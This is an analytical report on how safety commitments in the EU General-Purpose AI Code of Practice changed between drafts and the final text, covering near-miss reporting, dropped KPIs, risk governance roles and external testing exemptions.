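# How technical safety commitments survive multistakeholder drafting of AI codes

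## AI codes, their drafts and how to compare them

An AI code of practice is a set of commitments on how companies develop, test and release AI models. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Committees write many of these codes through multistakeholder drafting, which proceeds in rounds. In each round, the drafters publish a text, receive comments from companies, campaign groups, academics and governments, and revise it. Over these rounds, they may keep, tighten, loosen or remove a specific safety measure, such as a promise to let outside experts test a model before its release.

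The drafting of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI code) is unusually well documented, because its drafters published three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build products on it. In EU usage, a provider is a company that develops such a model and puts it on the market. Providers that have signed the code are its signatories.

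### Codes, laws, standards and pledges

A law binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company agrees, and an authority can punish breaches. A technical standard is a specification that experts agree on in a standards body, usually in enough detail for an engineer to test a product against it. In the EU, European standards bodies write some standards, called harmonised standards, at the European Commission's request. If a company follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company pledge is a promise that a company makes in its own name, alone or alongside competitors, and often nobody outside the company is responsible for checking it.

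The GPAI code is voluntary, like a pledge, but it spells out duties that the EU's AI Act of 2024 already imposes. The main reason to sign is to help show compliance with those duties. Under recital 117 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers "should be able to rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance". A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties and, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, may show by other appropriate methods that it meets them. Signing therefore makes compliance somewhat more predictable, because the provider can follow a known list of steps instead of building its own case.

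The safety and security chapter of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". All three drafts contained the same reservation. Legislators reserved the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, so the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch overstates the effect of adherence to the code when it says that adherence creates such a presumption.

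### The articles behind the GPAI code

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm linked to the most capable general-purpose models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion. The wording is broad. For example, providers must report incidents "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a deadline in days.

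Article 56 is the basis for codes that fill in such detail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the AI Board, where the member states sit, must together assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish their assessment. The Commission may then approve the code and give it "general validity" throughout the Union, according to the text of the Act hosted by the Future of Life Institute. Paragraph 9 of Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the codes. It also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, so a provider that disliked the drafts could not count on avoiding rules if they failed.

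The code is also provisional. Its drafters described it as a bridge until harmonised standards exist. The Act's duties for providers applied from August 2025, but datenrecht.ch reported that the standards were expected from August 2027. The Commission's enforcement powers, such as requesting information or recalling a model, were to start on 2 August 2026. The drafters worked from the 2024 text of the Act, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended on 8 July 2026.

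### Who wrote the code, and when

The AI Office chose thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and their lack of financial interests in the outcome. They led four working groups: one on transparency and copyright, one on assessing systemic risk, one on technical measures against it, and one on providers' internal governance. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the technical group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the governance group. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), around 1,000 stakeholders took part, including representatives of member states and observers from outside the EU. Providers also had their own workshops, which gave them an advantage in access that critics of the process later raised.

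| Text | Published | Comments due | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | before drafting began | September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | no figure in the drafts |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – | – |

The schedule slipped twice. Agence Europe, in *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, noted that the third draft had been due in the week of 17 February. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Commission released the final text on 10 July. That was almost ten weeks after the legal deadline.

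The pace was also uneven, which affects how much can be inferred from a change. The chairs had three weeks between the close of comments on the first draft and the publication of the second. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they warned that new wording might not last and that they might not yet have reached passages that had stayed the same. An unchanged clause in December 2024 is therefore weak evidence that anyone had decided to keep it. The chairs had more than three months between the end of the last comment round and the final text. In one note to the third draft they still referred to a coming "fourth draft", but the next version they published was the final one.

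### What the code contains

The final code has three separately authored chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk, and it contains most of the technical measures. It has two levels: Commitments, which are general promises, and Measures, which set out specific steps to fulfil them. The first two drafts had a further level of key performance indicators (KPIs), which were numbers or documented facts for checking compliance. The chairs removed them in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told readers not to expect them back.

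Under the safety chapter, a provider writes a Framework, its policy for assessing and reducing systemic risk, and gives the AI Office access to it. Before placing a model on the market, the provider applies the Framework to it by identifying and analysing the risks, deciding whether they are acceptable and adding protections if they are not. It records all this in a Model Report and sends the report to the AI Office. At some points, external evaluators test the model or review the risk assessment. These evaluators are qualified people or bodies that are financially and managerially independent of the provider. After release, the provider monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents.

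### How to compare two versions of a clause

Six features settle how much a provider has promised: the verb, the trigger, the timing, any number, who checks, and the exemptions.

The verb is the easiest feature to spot, but it still causes mistakes. The chairs used "commit to", "shall" and "will" at one stage or another, and all three mark a promise, so swapping one for another doesn't change the substance. "Are encouraged to" marks a suggestion. Some phrases fall in between. Under the third draft, signatories "shall consider notifying" the AI Office of certain models that they use only internally, which obliges them only to think about doing so. The words that introduce lists also affect what is required. In the final text's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define "including" as the start of a required minimum. The glossary gives "such as" no special definition, so what follows it is an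 example.

The trigger is the event that activates a duty. Some triggers are precise, such as a model's training run crossing a set compute threshold. Others, such as "reasonable grounds to believe" that a risk has changed, leave the first judgement to the provider. The timing of a report can matter more than its content, because an authority has a chance to react before a launch only if the report arrives beforehand. Setting a number avoids argument over vague wording. In the second draft, for instance, the chairs set a limit of five business days for showing the AI Office an updated Framework, where the first draft had promised only access to the latest version.

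Who checks a commitment depends on where the evidence goes. A provider may have to send a document to the AI Office, keep it on file in case the Office asks for it, or publish it, or it may not have to show the document to anyone. Exemptions can undo any of the other five. Some are modest, such as the one in the final text that lets small and medium-sized companies put less detail in their Model Reports.

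After a comparison on these six points, one or more of seven labels describes what happened to a measure between two texts.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Same duty under the same conditions, even if the wording differs | Five business days to share an updated Framework, December 2024 to July 2025 |
| Strengthened | The duty covers more cases, falls due sooner or gets a stricter check | Wider search for serious incidents, March 2025 |
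| Added | The earlier text has no counterpart | Near-misses as a reason to update a Model Report, July 2025 |
| Narrowed | Still a duty, but for fewer cases, later or with more exemptions | Near-miss reporting, first draft to final text |
| Made optional | A promise becomes a suggestion or an example | Near-miss reporting, December 2024 |
| Moved | The content sits under another clause | Plans for responding to incidents, December 2024 |
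| Dropped | No clause anywhere in the new text does the job | KPIs, March 2025 |

A draft's length is a poor guide to its strictness. The second draft's clause on serious incidents included a sentence that let signatories concentrate on incidents "more feasible to identify", and its list omitted violations of fundamental-rights law. Some commenters objected, and the chairs widened the duty by removing the sentence from the third draft.

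A clause missing from its old place may have been moved. The promise to report serious incidents was Measure 18 in the first draft, Commitment 17 in the second, Commitment II.12 in the third and Commitment 9 in the final text. In the first draft, Sub-Measure 18.2 covered readiness to respond to incidents. Some commenters thought it belonged elsewhere in the code, and the chairs moved it to Measure 4.5 of the second draft. Anyone comparing only the incident clauses would wrongly record it as dropped. Names also change, and the first draft's "Safety and Security Report" later became the Model Report. It is safer to search each new version for what a clause does, whatever its number or name.

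### An example: near-misses through four texts

A near-miss is an event that almost became a serious incident. The AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has happened: a death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a model recommends a lethal dose of a drug and a nurse notices in time, no serious incident has occurred, but the regulator might well want to know about it.

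The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) would have committed signatories, in Sub-Measure 18.1, to set up processes to identify, document and report "serious incidents and near-misses" to the AI Office. The wording was firm and the reports would have gone to a regulator, but the clause did not define a near-miss or set a deadline for reporting one. The parent Measure 18 also covered only serious incidents.

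The chairs gave that mismatch between the two levels of the first draft as the reason for their next change. In the second draft, signatories "are encouraged to also report near-misses". The explanatory box below the clause describes near-miss reporting as "added" as an encouraged action, but compared with the first draft, the change made a duty optional. The chairs could equally well have fixed the inconsistency by writing near-misses into the parent measure, and the box doesn't explain why they chose the weaker fix. It also cites the old clauses by the new draft's numbering, as Commitment 17 and Measure 17.1, so a reader who looks up number 17 in the first draft will find testing by independent experts.

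The duty returned in the third draft, in March 2025, in a form narrower than the first draft's but stronger than the second's. Measure II.12.2 listed the information that signatories "shall" report about a serious incident, and the last item was any known near-miss in which a similar incident had almost occurred beforehand. The near-miss the nurse caught would therefore have stayed between the hospital and the provider unless a patient elsewhere later came to harm in a similar way. The explanatory box no longer mentioned near-misses.

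One plausible legal reason is that Article 55 covers "relevant information about serious incidents", and a close call fits those words more easily if an actual incident followed it. The chairs also proposed a recital, an introductory statement of reasons, arguing that information leading up to an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of the incident. On that view, providers have to keep records before anything goes wrong.

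In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft objected that the near-miss duty had an unclear scope, went beyond the Act and would draw limited staff away from confirmed incidents. It recommended removing the obligation, but the amendment it suggested would have made such reporting voluntary. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the German economics ministry on 8 April 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbying.

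The complaint about scope was fair, since no draft had a glossary-style definition and "close to occurring" can be read broadly or narrowly. The legal complaint is weaker against the third draft than it would have been against the first, because the third draft limited the duty to events connected with an incident that providers had to report anyway.

The final text contains neither of Microsoft's remedies. Measure 9.2 requires signatories to include in their incident reporting any patterns they detected while monitoring the model that they can reasonably connect to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". Providers must still report near misses that form part of such a pattern, but a single earlier near miss, which the third draft expressly covered, may no longer need to be reported. Samwald and colleagues also supplied the missing definition of a near miss: a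 situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did ...". This definition is, if anything, broader than the earlier wording.

Comparing only the incident clauses would miss three other places where the final text covers near-misses. Signatories must consider information about near-misses when they identify a model's risks (Measure 2.1). Near-misses may also be grounds for reassessing the Framework (Measure 1.3) and for updating the Model Report (Measure 7.6). The AI Office can therefore also learn of a near-miss from an updated Model Report, which the provider must send within five business days with an explanation of why it changed the report. This applies only if the near-miss has materially undermined the provider's case that the model's risks are acceptable, and the provider makes that judgement first.

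The final text has a narrower duty to report near-misses than the first draft, but it adds duties for the company to learn from them internally. In the hospital example, the AI Office would probably hear nothing unless the provider concluded that the error cast doubt on its whole risk assessment.

### Gaps in the comment record

The reasons for changes like these have to come from the comment record, meaning the submissions, the summaries of them and the drafters' own explanations. It is patchy. On the form for the first round, *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), participants rated every section, measure and sub-measure, which must have produced a detailed map of support and opposition. The AI Office did not publish all the individual responses. Some authors posted their own, as the German internet industry association did with 

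## Numerical targets in the EU code for general-purpose AI

The chairs removed the key performance indicators (KPIs) from the GPAI code but kept many of the underlying duties. The change therefore shows fairly clearly what a safety measure loses, and occasionally gains, when drafters remove its numerical target.

### From first promise to removal

Under Article 56 of the AI Act, codes include key performance indicators (KPIs) "as appropriate", and these should reflect differences in company size. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs placed KPIs below Measures and Sub-Measures and attributed the gaps to lack of time. They also wrote that a KPI should be specific, hard to circumvent, and free of unnecessary proxies, meaning stand-ins that are easier to count than the thing that matters. Some of their later KPIs would be hard to reconcile with these conditions.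 The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* asked participants which KPI they would add to each measure.

The systemic-risk part of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, listed 49 "potential" key performance indicators (KPIs), 25 of which had an explicit numerical target. The chairs called the KPIs preliminary, asked for comments and expected the final code to go into more detail. Twelve weeks later, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* removed the KPIs and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The third draft gives no reason for removing them.

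Sixteen of the 49 KPIs concerned gathering evidence about a model, mainly through testing. The Commitments on safety mitigations and on incident reporting had no KPIs. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies therefore overstated the coverage when she wrote in *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase* (2025) that the draft had specific KPIs for each measure.

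### What the targets measured

Nine of the 25 targets were 100% and added little to the Measures they belonged to. For example, signatories already committed to define risk tiers, or levels of danger, for every systemic risk they identified. KPI 4.2.1 set a 100% target for the share of risks with a tier marked as unacceptable. The other targets set levels that the Measures had left open, and the most demanding concerned research effort and the quality of tests.

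| KPI | What it counted | Target for larger firms | Target for small and medium-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7.1 | Share of research hours spent on exploratory safety research | 10% | 0% |
| 10.4.1 | Engineering hours on drawing out a model's abilities in tests for the highest risk tiers, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% | 75% |
| 10.2.1 | Share of evaluations for the highest risk tier that are state of the art | 80% | 80% |
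| 10.3.2 | Share of evaluations for the highest risk tier that someone has reproduced | 50% | 50% |
| 10.3.3 | Share of evaluations that other researchers can readily run | 25% | 0% |
| 10.8.1 | Parties that received guidance on best practice | 10 | 0 |
| 10.8.2 | New testing tools shared with at least five others | 3 | 0 |

The zero for exploratory research also covered any provider that released only open-source models, whatever its size.

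KPI 10.4.1 concerned elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for instance by training it further, giving it tools or switching off its safeguards. Without elicitation, a test may understate what a determined attacker could achieve with the model. If a lab's largest non-safety project took 200,000 engineering hours, the target would have been 150,000 hours. But the chairs wrote of an "average percentage" for the evaluations concerned, so it is unclear whether the target applied to all of them together or to each one separately. A lab with ten such evaluations would have needed 150,000 hours in total under the first reading and 1.5 million under the second.

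The 80% target had a different weakness. The chairs defined state-of-the-art evaluations as those most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators, but they did not assign anyone to find out what most researchers thought. A percentage target can also discourage extra testing. A lab with eight accepted tests and two experimental ones scores 80%. If it adds a third experimental test to its Model Report, its score falls to 73%, even though the AI Office learns more.

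Some numerical targets were weaker than the commitments they accompanied. Under Measure 10.2, signatories committed to state-of-the-art evaluations, but the KPI allowed a fifth of them to fall below that standard. Under Measure 10.4, they committed to "roughly matching" the elicitation effort of their leading non-safety research projects, but the KPI was three quarters of that effort. By removing these numbers, the chairs eliminated both the leeway for providers and a measure the AI Office could have used to check compliance.

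### An example: one million research hours

If researchers at a large lab worked one million hours a year (about 590 full-time jobs at 1,700 hours each), KPI 10.7.1 would have set a target of 100,000 hours, or about 59 jobs, for exploratory safety research. Measure 10.7 describes this research as open-ended work, such as red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), that also looks for abilities and tendencies not yet identified.

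If the lab already spent 40,000 hours on such work, it could move another 60,000 hours from other research. If it hired instead, it would need about 66,700 new hours, because new staff also raise the total.

An auditor could begin by comparing the totals from timesheets and project codes with the payroll. It would be harder to sample projects, read their plans and results, and ask the researchers what they had been looking for. To do this, the auditor would need to know what counts as exploratory safety research, and what counts as research at all. The chairs gave a few examples of exploratory safety research but did not define research.

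The lab could therefore reach 10% by relabeling existing work, without doing any more safety work. It could reclassify 60,000 hours of routine product checks as exploratory research. Or it could reclassify 600,000 hours of other research as product engineering, so that the same 40,000 hours of safety work become 10% of the remaining 400,000.

Staff hours are also a poor guide to results. If the lab automated its red teaming and then found as many problems in 20,000 staff hours as it had in 100,000 before, its score would drop. The chairs' drafting principles warned against this kind of proxy.

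### Who wanted targets and who opposed them

The main argument for numerical targets is that they let officials compare labs. If one lab reports 4% exploratory work and another 12%, an official can see the difference and ask about it. When both report only an "appropriate" amount, the official first has to win an argument about what that means.

According to CSIS, civil society organisations pressed for stricter and more detailed obligations, and industry pushed back. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" in the second draft and wanted firm requirements instead, along with standardised templates. Computer scientists on the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee made a more technical case for measurement. Their *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025) proposed a set of metrics for scientific rigour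 instead of a single gold standard. The metrics, such as whether others can verify the findings and whether researchers declare competing interests, would be regularly checked for effectiveness.

Microsoft criticized the hours targets in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, which its German subsidiary sent to the German economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister. The company argued that a fixed percentage of engineering hours would lock in current methods of risk assessment and give labs no reason to develop better techniques or automate their testing. The red-teaming example above supports this argument.

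A group of model providers focused on burden and scope in a joint paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. Under KPIs 6.4.1 and 6.4.2, signatories would have had to re-run all relevant evaluations for the highest risk tier every six months, and half of those for lower tiers. The companies wanted to repeat evaluations only after material changes, so that safety staff could do more useful work. They also opposed the targets for sharing tools and best practices, citing intellectual property and competition. Their comments on risk assessment didn't mention the targets for research hours, elicitation or reproduction.

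CCIA, a technology trade association, also criticized the lower targets for small firms, complaining in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that legislators had already rejected different treatment for smaller and larger developers. As an objection to the KPIs, this is hard to reconcile with Article 56, which ties KPIs to company size. Caroli had the opposite worry about one passage on sharing tools. It suggested that signatories consider hiring extra support staff, which she thought only large companies could manage.

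Microsoft's argument is convincing against targets for hours but much weaker against targets for the quality of evidence. A lab can't easily use relabeling to meet a target of having half of its most important evaluations reproduced, and it remains free to choose how it tests. The same is true of KPI 10.3.4, under which labs would have reported the uncertainty of every evaluation they used as evidence. Microsoft had asked for KPIs that were "as streamlined and outcome oriented as possible", which leaves room for some KPIs. The chairs could have dropped the targets for hours and kept those for the quality of evidence. They didn't explain why they removed both, so it is impossible to tell whether they considered that option.

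### What replaced the numbers

In the third draft, signatories still committed to rigorous risk analysis and state-of-the-art evaluations, with a depth "as appropriate" to the risk. LexisNexis (2025) described the change as a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations. This is partly right, because providers gained freedom over their methods, but the chairs didn't replace the hours with measurable results.

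The final text kept the duties behind the two effort targets. Providers must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in their evaluations, but need not spend a minimum share of research time on it. Their elicitation must match what relevant attackers could achieve. The second draft had already stated this aim, alongside the comparison with the lab's own projects. Matching attackers' abilities is a better standard than counting hours because it relates to the danger, but it is harder to check because someone has to estimate how skilled the attackers are.

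The final text relies on reporting instead of KPIs, and the AI Office judges from the Model Report whether a provider's tests are good enough. The lab with 40,000 exploratory hours would have missed the KPI 10.7.1 target by six percentage points. The AI Office would now have to show that the lab's open-ended testing was inadequate for the risk, which takes more expertise and leaves more room for dispute.

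A standard form can make providers comparable without numerical targets. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, asked for ready-made templates in its response to the first draft, and on this point it agreed with the campaigners at CAIDP. The chairs added such a form to the third draft, but only for the general documentation that the transparency section requires.

Dropping the KPIs did not satisfy the companies. In April 2025, Microsoft still called provisions of the third draft "overly complex, inflexible" in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Twelve digital industry associations called the same draft encouraging but insufficient and its reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final text, published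 in July, as simpler than the early drafts, but complained that its assessment duties were very extensive yet vaguely worded. Some of that vagueness probably results from removing the numerical targets.

### From a Chief Risk Officer to Commitment 8

An outsider could have checked KPI 14.1 in minutes, although it set no percentage. Larger providers were expected to have appointed a Chief Risk Officer "or equivalent", with a well-staffed team, to support and oversee systemic risk management. Small and medium-sized firms needed only a named executive with enough time and support. The chairs took the structure from the Three Lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors. In that model, the teams that run the business are responsible for its risks, a separate risk function supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check both. KPI 14.2 added a board-level committee, such as a risk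 or audit committee, and an internal audit function that reported directly to it.

The chairs said they had added these KPIs because stakeholders wanted robust oversight. In their joint position paper, the providers called Commitment 14 and its KPIs "overly prescriptive and cumbersome" and argued that a code should not dictate reporting lines or audit functions.

Both sides got part of what they wanted in Commitment 8 of the final text. Under Measure 8.1, providers must define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. These correspond closely to the board committee, the business teams, the Chief Risk Officer and the internal auditors of the second draft. The final text still mentions a Chief Risk Officer, but only as an example of who might hold the support and monitoring role.

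Another part of the Commitment became stronger. The second draft only encouraged signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, but Measure 8.3 now requires it. Measure 8.2 requires appropriate staff, money, information and computing power for the people with risk responsibilities, but doesn't specify how much is appropriate.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) added more detail on 28 October 2026, over fifteen months after the final text. The report covers how providers should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It bases its interpretation on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of each Measure, and compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It gives priorities for all three Measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, which it considers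 most in need of clarification. Measure 8.1 replaced the Chief Risk Officer KPI, so in this case detail did return as guidance.

The checklist has less formal force than a KPI in the code would have had, because signatories agreed to follow Commitment 8, not a checklist that appeared later. It may still matter in practice, because the AI Office, which assesses whether providers comply, is part of the Commission. A provider that ignores the checklist should probably expect to explain why its own arrangement works as well.

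The chairs had also leaned towards giving guidance a larger role. In the preamble to the third draft, signatories would recognise that the code is to be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. It is doubtful whether an interpretive report counts as such guidance. In their joint paper, providers had anticipated the problem in another part of the second draft, on incident reporting. They offered to "commit to considering" future guidance but refused to promise to follow documents that had not yet been written.

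Companies and campaigners could comment on KPI 14.1 before it bound anyone, but the Commission's description of how it prepared the checklist mentions no comment round. The Commission can also revise a checklist on its own, whereas signatories would have to sign any update to the code, according to the third draft's preamble.

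## Testing by outside experts in the EU code

From the first draft onwards, the chairs wanted independent experts to test models with systemic risk as well, because a provider that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the result. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) describes compulsory testing before release as arguably the most contentious measure of the drafting process. The duty survived, but the chairs changed its conditions in every round.

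### From a general duty to a conditional one

Sub-Measure 17.1 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or third-party evaluators, with no exemption. The parent Measure 17 was softer, committing them to "enable" independent assessment "as appropriate", especially for the most severe risks. The chairs' open questions included when such testing might be "counterproductive or unnecessary" and how to allow for an immature evaluation industry. The chairs also left "sufficient" undefined, so a provider could have argued that one brief outside test was enough.

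Measure 16.1 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made the duty conditional. Signatories would bring in external assessors for a particular systemic risk in either of two situations:

- The provider could not give "sufficient evidence" that its model added no risk beyond that of systemic-risk models already on the EU market.
- The provider lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the work required sensitive national security information.

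If a good-faith search turned up no qualified assessor, the provider could rely on its own assessment and explain this in the Model Report.

Providers could easily have avoided the first condition, because they judged their own evidence and similarity to a model already on sale was enough. The chairs defined similar models as those that most AI safety researchers would expect to have "a very similar risk profile". As with the draft's definition of state-of-the-art evaluations, nobody was assigned to ask those researchers, although a provider in doubt could ask the AI Office. The comparison model could also belong to a competitor, and nobody needed to have assessed it under the code. If one company had released a dangerous model, another could have cited it to skip outside tests of its own similar model.

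### How the third draft made self-exclusion harder

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, welcomed changes in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that "make it harder for providers to self-exclude from independent external assessment". The wording of Measure II.11.1 supports her claim.

External assessment became the default for every systemic risk the provider identified, unless the model qualified for an exemption. For an exemption based on comparison with another model, that other model had to have gone through the code's own risk process or been on the market before 2 May 2025. It also had to have no known material safety flaws. The provider needed to know its design and safeguards well, which would have ruled out most competitors' closed models.

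The chairs also replaced the imagined survey of researchers with checkable criteria. The new model had to score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no additional modalities (such as images or speech), capabilities or affordances (such as access to tools). The provider had to foresee no new ways the model could cause systemic harm.

The code also became stricter about failed searches. Providers had to use their best efforts to find an assessor, for example through a public call lasting at least two weeks. If they found nobody, they had to count the missing assessment as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks were acceptable.

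Other changes in the same draft helped providers. The duty would not start until 2 November 2025, to give them time to find assessors. The chairs exempted "safely derived" models, such as fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model that had already met the code's criteria. A provider could also reject an assessor who refused to protect trade secrets, even if no other was available. After complaints, the chairs stopped naming the AI Office as a possible tester.

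The drafters also removed the condition about missing expertise, so a provider without the right specialists no longer had to bring in outsiders if its model was similar to an older one. Measure II.4.11 still required a qualified evaluation team, internal or external. Marcus called the third draft "significant progress" overall but criticised its safeguards as "considerably diluted from the first draft".

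### The final duty

Samwald and colleagues moved the external testing duty to Appendix 3.5 in the final text, so none of the ten Commitments is dedicated to it. The appendix still binds signatories, because Measure 3.2 requires them to evaluate models as Appendix 3 specifies. They must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or they fail to appoint an evaluator despite an early search.

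The chairs narrowed the duty in two ways. The third draft required external "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the final text requires only the evaluations. An evaluator therefore tests the model but need not review the provider's argument that its risks are acceptable. The chairs also applied the "similarly safe" exemption to each risk separately. If a new model is better at cyberattacks but no better at biology, the provider needs outside testers only for the cyber risk. Under the third draft, higher cyber scores would have disqualified the whole model from the exemption.

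In other respects the duty became stronger. Appendix 3.5 has no grace period, and the public call given as an example now lasts 20 business days instead of two weeks. Evaluators must also have adequate working conditions. Depending on the test, these can include access to the model's chain of thought (its written intermediate reasoning) and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The final text describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while the third draft mentioned that period only as a possible sign that evaluators had enough time.

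### The "similarly safe" test, step by step

To use the exemption for a particular risk, a provider has to do the following:

1. **Choose a reference model.** It must have been on the market before 10 July 2025, or have completed the code's full risk process with an acceptable result and a Model Report at the AI Office.
2. **Confirm that it knows the reference model well enough.** The code assumes this for the provider's own models. For another company's model, the provider needs everything a full assessment would require, including the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.
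3. **Look for reasons to doubt the reference model.** There must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.
4. **Compare the possible routes to harm.** The provider must not foresee a materially different risk scenario for the new model.
5. **Compare the scores.** On relevant, state-of-the-art but quick benchmarks, the new model must score no higher, within a negligible margin. The provider may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
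6. **Compare the designs.** No known difference in architecture, capabilities, behaviour or safeguards may foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there must be no other reason to expect one.

The provider must leave a safety margin for missing information and measurement errors. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

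The exemption is somewhat wider than in the third draft, which excluded any model with an extra modality. Under the final text, a provider could add speech to an existing model and still qualify if it had good reason to think the addition didn't materially increase the risk.

Small gains could also accumulate. Suppose a model scores 50 on a cyberattack benchmark and each new version gains one point, which the provider considers minor, so that the tenth new version scores 60. If each version could be the reference for the next, outsiders would never have tested the ten-point improvement. The final text probably prevents this, because a newer reference model must have completed the full risk process, and Appendix 2.2 treats exempt models as having skipped parts of it. But Samwald and colleagues don't say directly that an exempt model can't be a reference, and a provider might read the passage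 differently.

The provider itself decides whether it qualifies for the exemption. It must justify that decision in the Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit an interim report on time and the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must describe whether and how external evaluators influenced the decision to release the model, but it need not justify the exemption. The Office could therefore learn at launch that no outside expert had tested a model, and find out why three weeks later.

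### Three invented models under the four texts

Suppose a lab with capable staff has three models, all with systemic risk. The first is a clear advance on every model on sale, and several evaluators are willing to test it. The second is a variant of the lab's own fully assessed model. Engineers have adjusted the variant to write better German without changing its tools or raising its benchmark scores. The third is unusually strong in nuclear engineering and adds to existing risks, but the lab cannot find an evaluator with the right knowledge and security arrangements.

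| Text | Clear advance | Close variant | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Outside test required | Required under 17.1, though Measure 17 says "as appropriate" | Required, with no exemption for a failed search |
| Second draft | Required for each risk the model increases | Not required | Not required after a good-faith search; the lab explains why |
| Third draft | Required for all identified risks, from 2 November 2025 | Not required | Not required after best efforts; the lab counts the gap as uncertainty |
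| Final text | Required for each risk on which it is not "similarly safe" | Not required; the lab justifies the exemption | Not required after an early search; the lab counts the gap as uncertainty and explains it |

Every version requires outside testing for the model that is a clear advance, so the chairs kept the duty where a new model is most likely to bring new dangers. Exempting the German-language variant is also reasonable, since another round of tests would probably reveal little and take up the time of scarce evaluators.

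The outside testing requirement is weakest for specialised models, because evaluators are hardest to find for risks that few people understand. These may also be the risks for which a second opinion is most useful. Under the final text, a lab that cannot find an evaluator may release the model only if it considers the risks acceptable after allowing for the missing test. The text sets no minimum for that allowance, so the lab could acknowledge the uncertainty and release the model anyway.

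A change of verb may widen this exemption. The third draft covered providers that "fail to identify" an assessor, while the final text covers those that "fail to appoint" one. A lab that found a suitable evaluator but could not agree on a price might qualify under the final wording. It would still have to show that it searched early and notified the evaluator promptly, which should prevent it from qualifying by making a last-minute request.

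### A young market and the fear of pre-approval

The chairs explained the conditions in a note to Measure 16.1 of the second draft. Providers had told them that the evaluation market was still young, that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other stakeholders insisted on mandatory testing before release. The chairs tried to satisfy both groups by specifying when outside assessment was appropriate.

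The argument that outside testing would not amount to pre-approval was convincing. Evaluators could not block a release, because their results would go into the Model Report, which was due only at deployment, and providers could disagree with their recommendations.

Delay was a more realistic concern, since a call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, followed by 20 business days of testing, takes eight weeks. A provider can avoid much of that delay by looking for evaluators while it is still training the model, which is presumably why the code calls for an early search.

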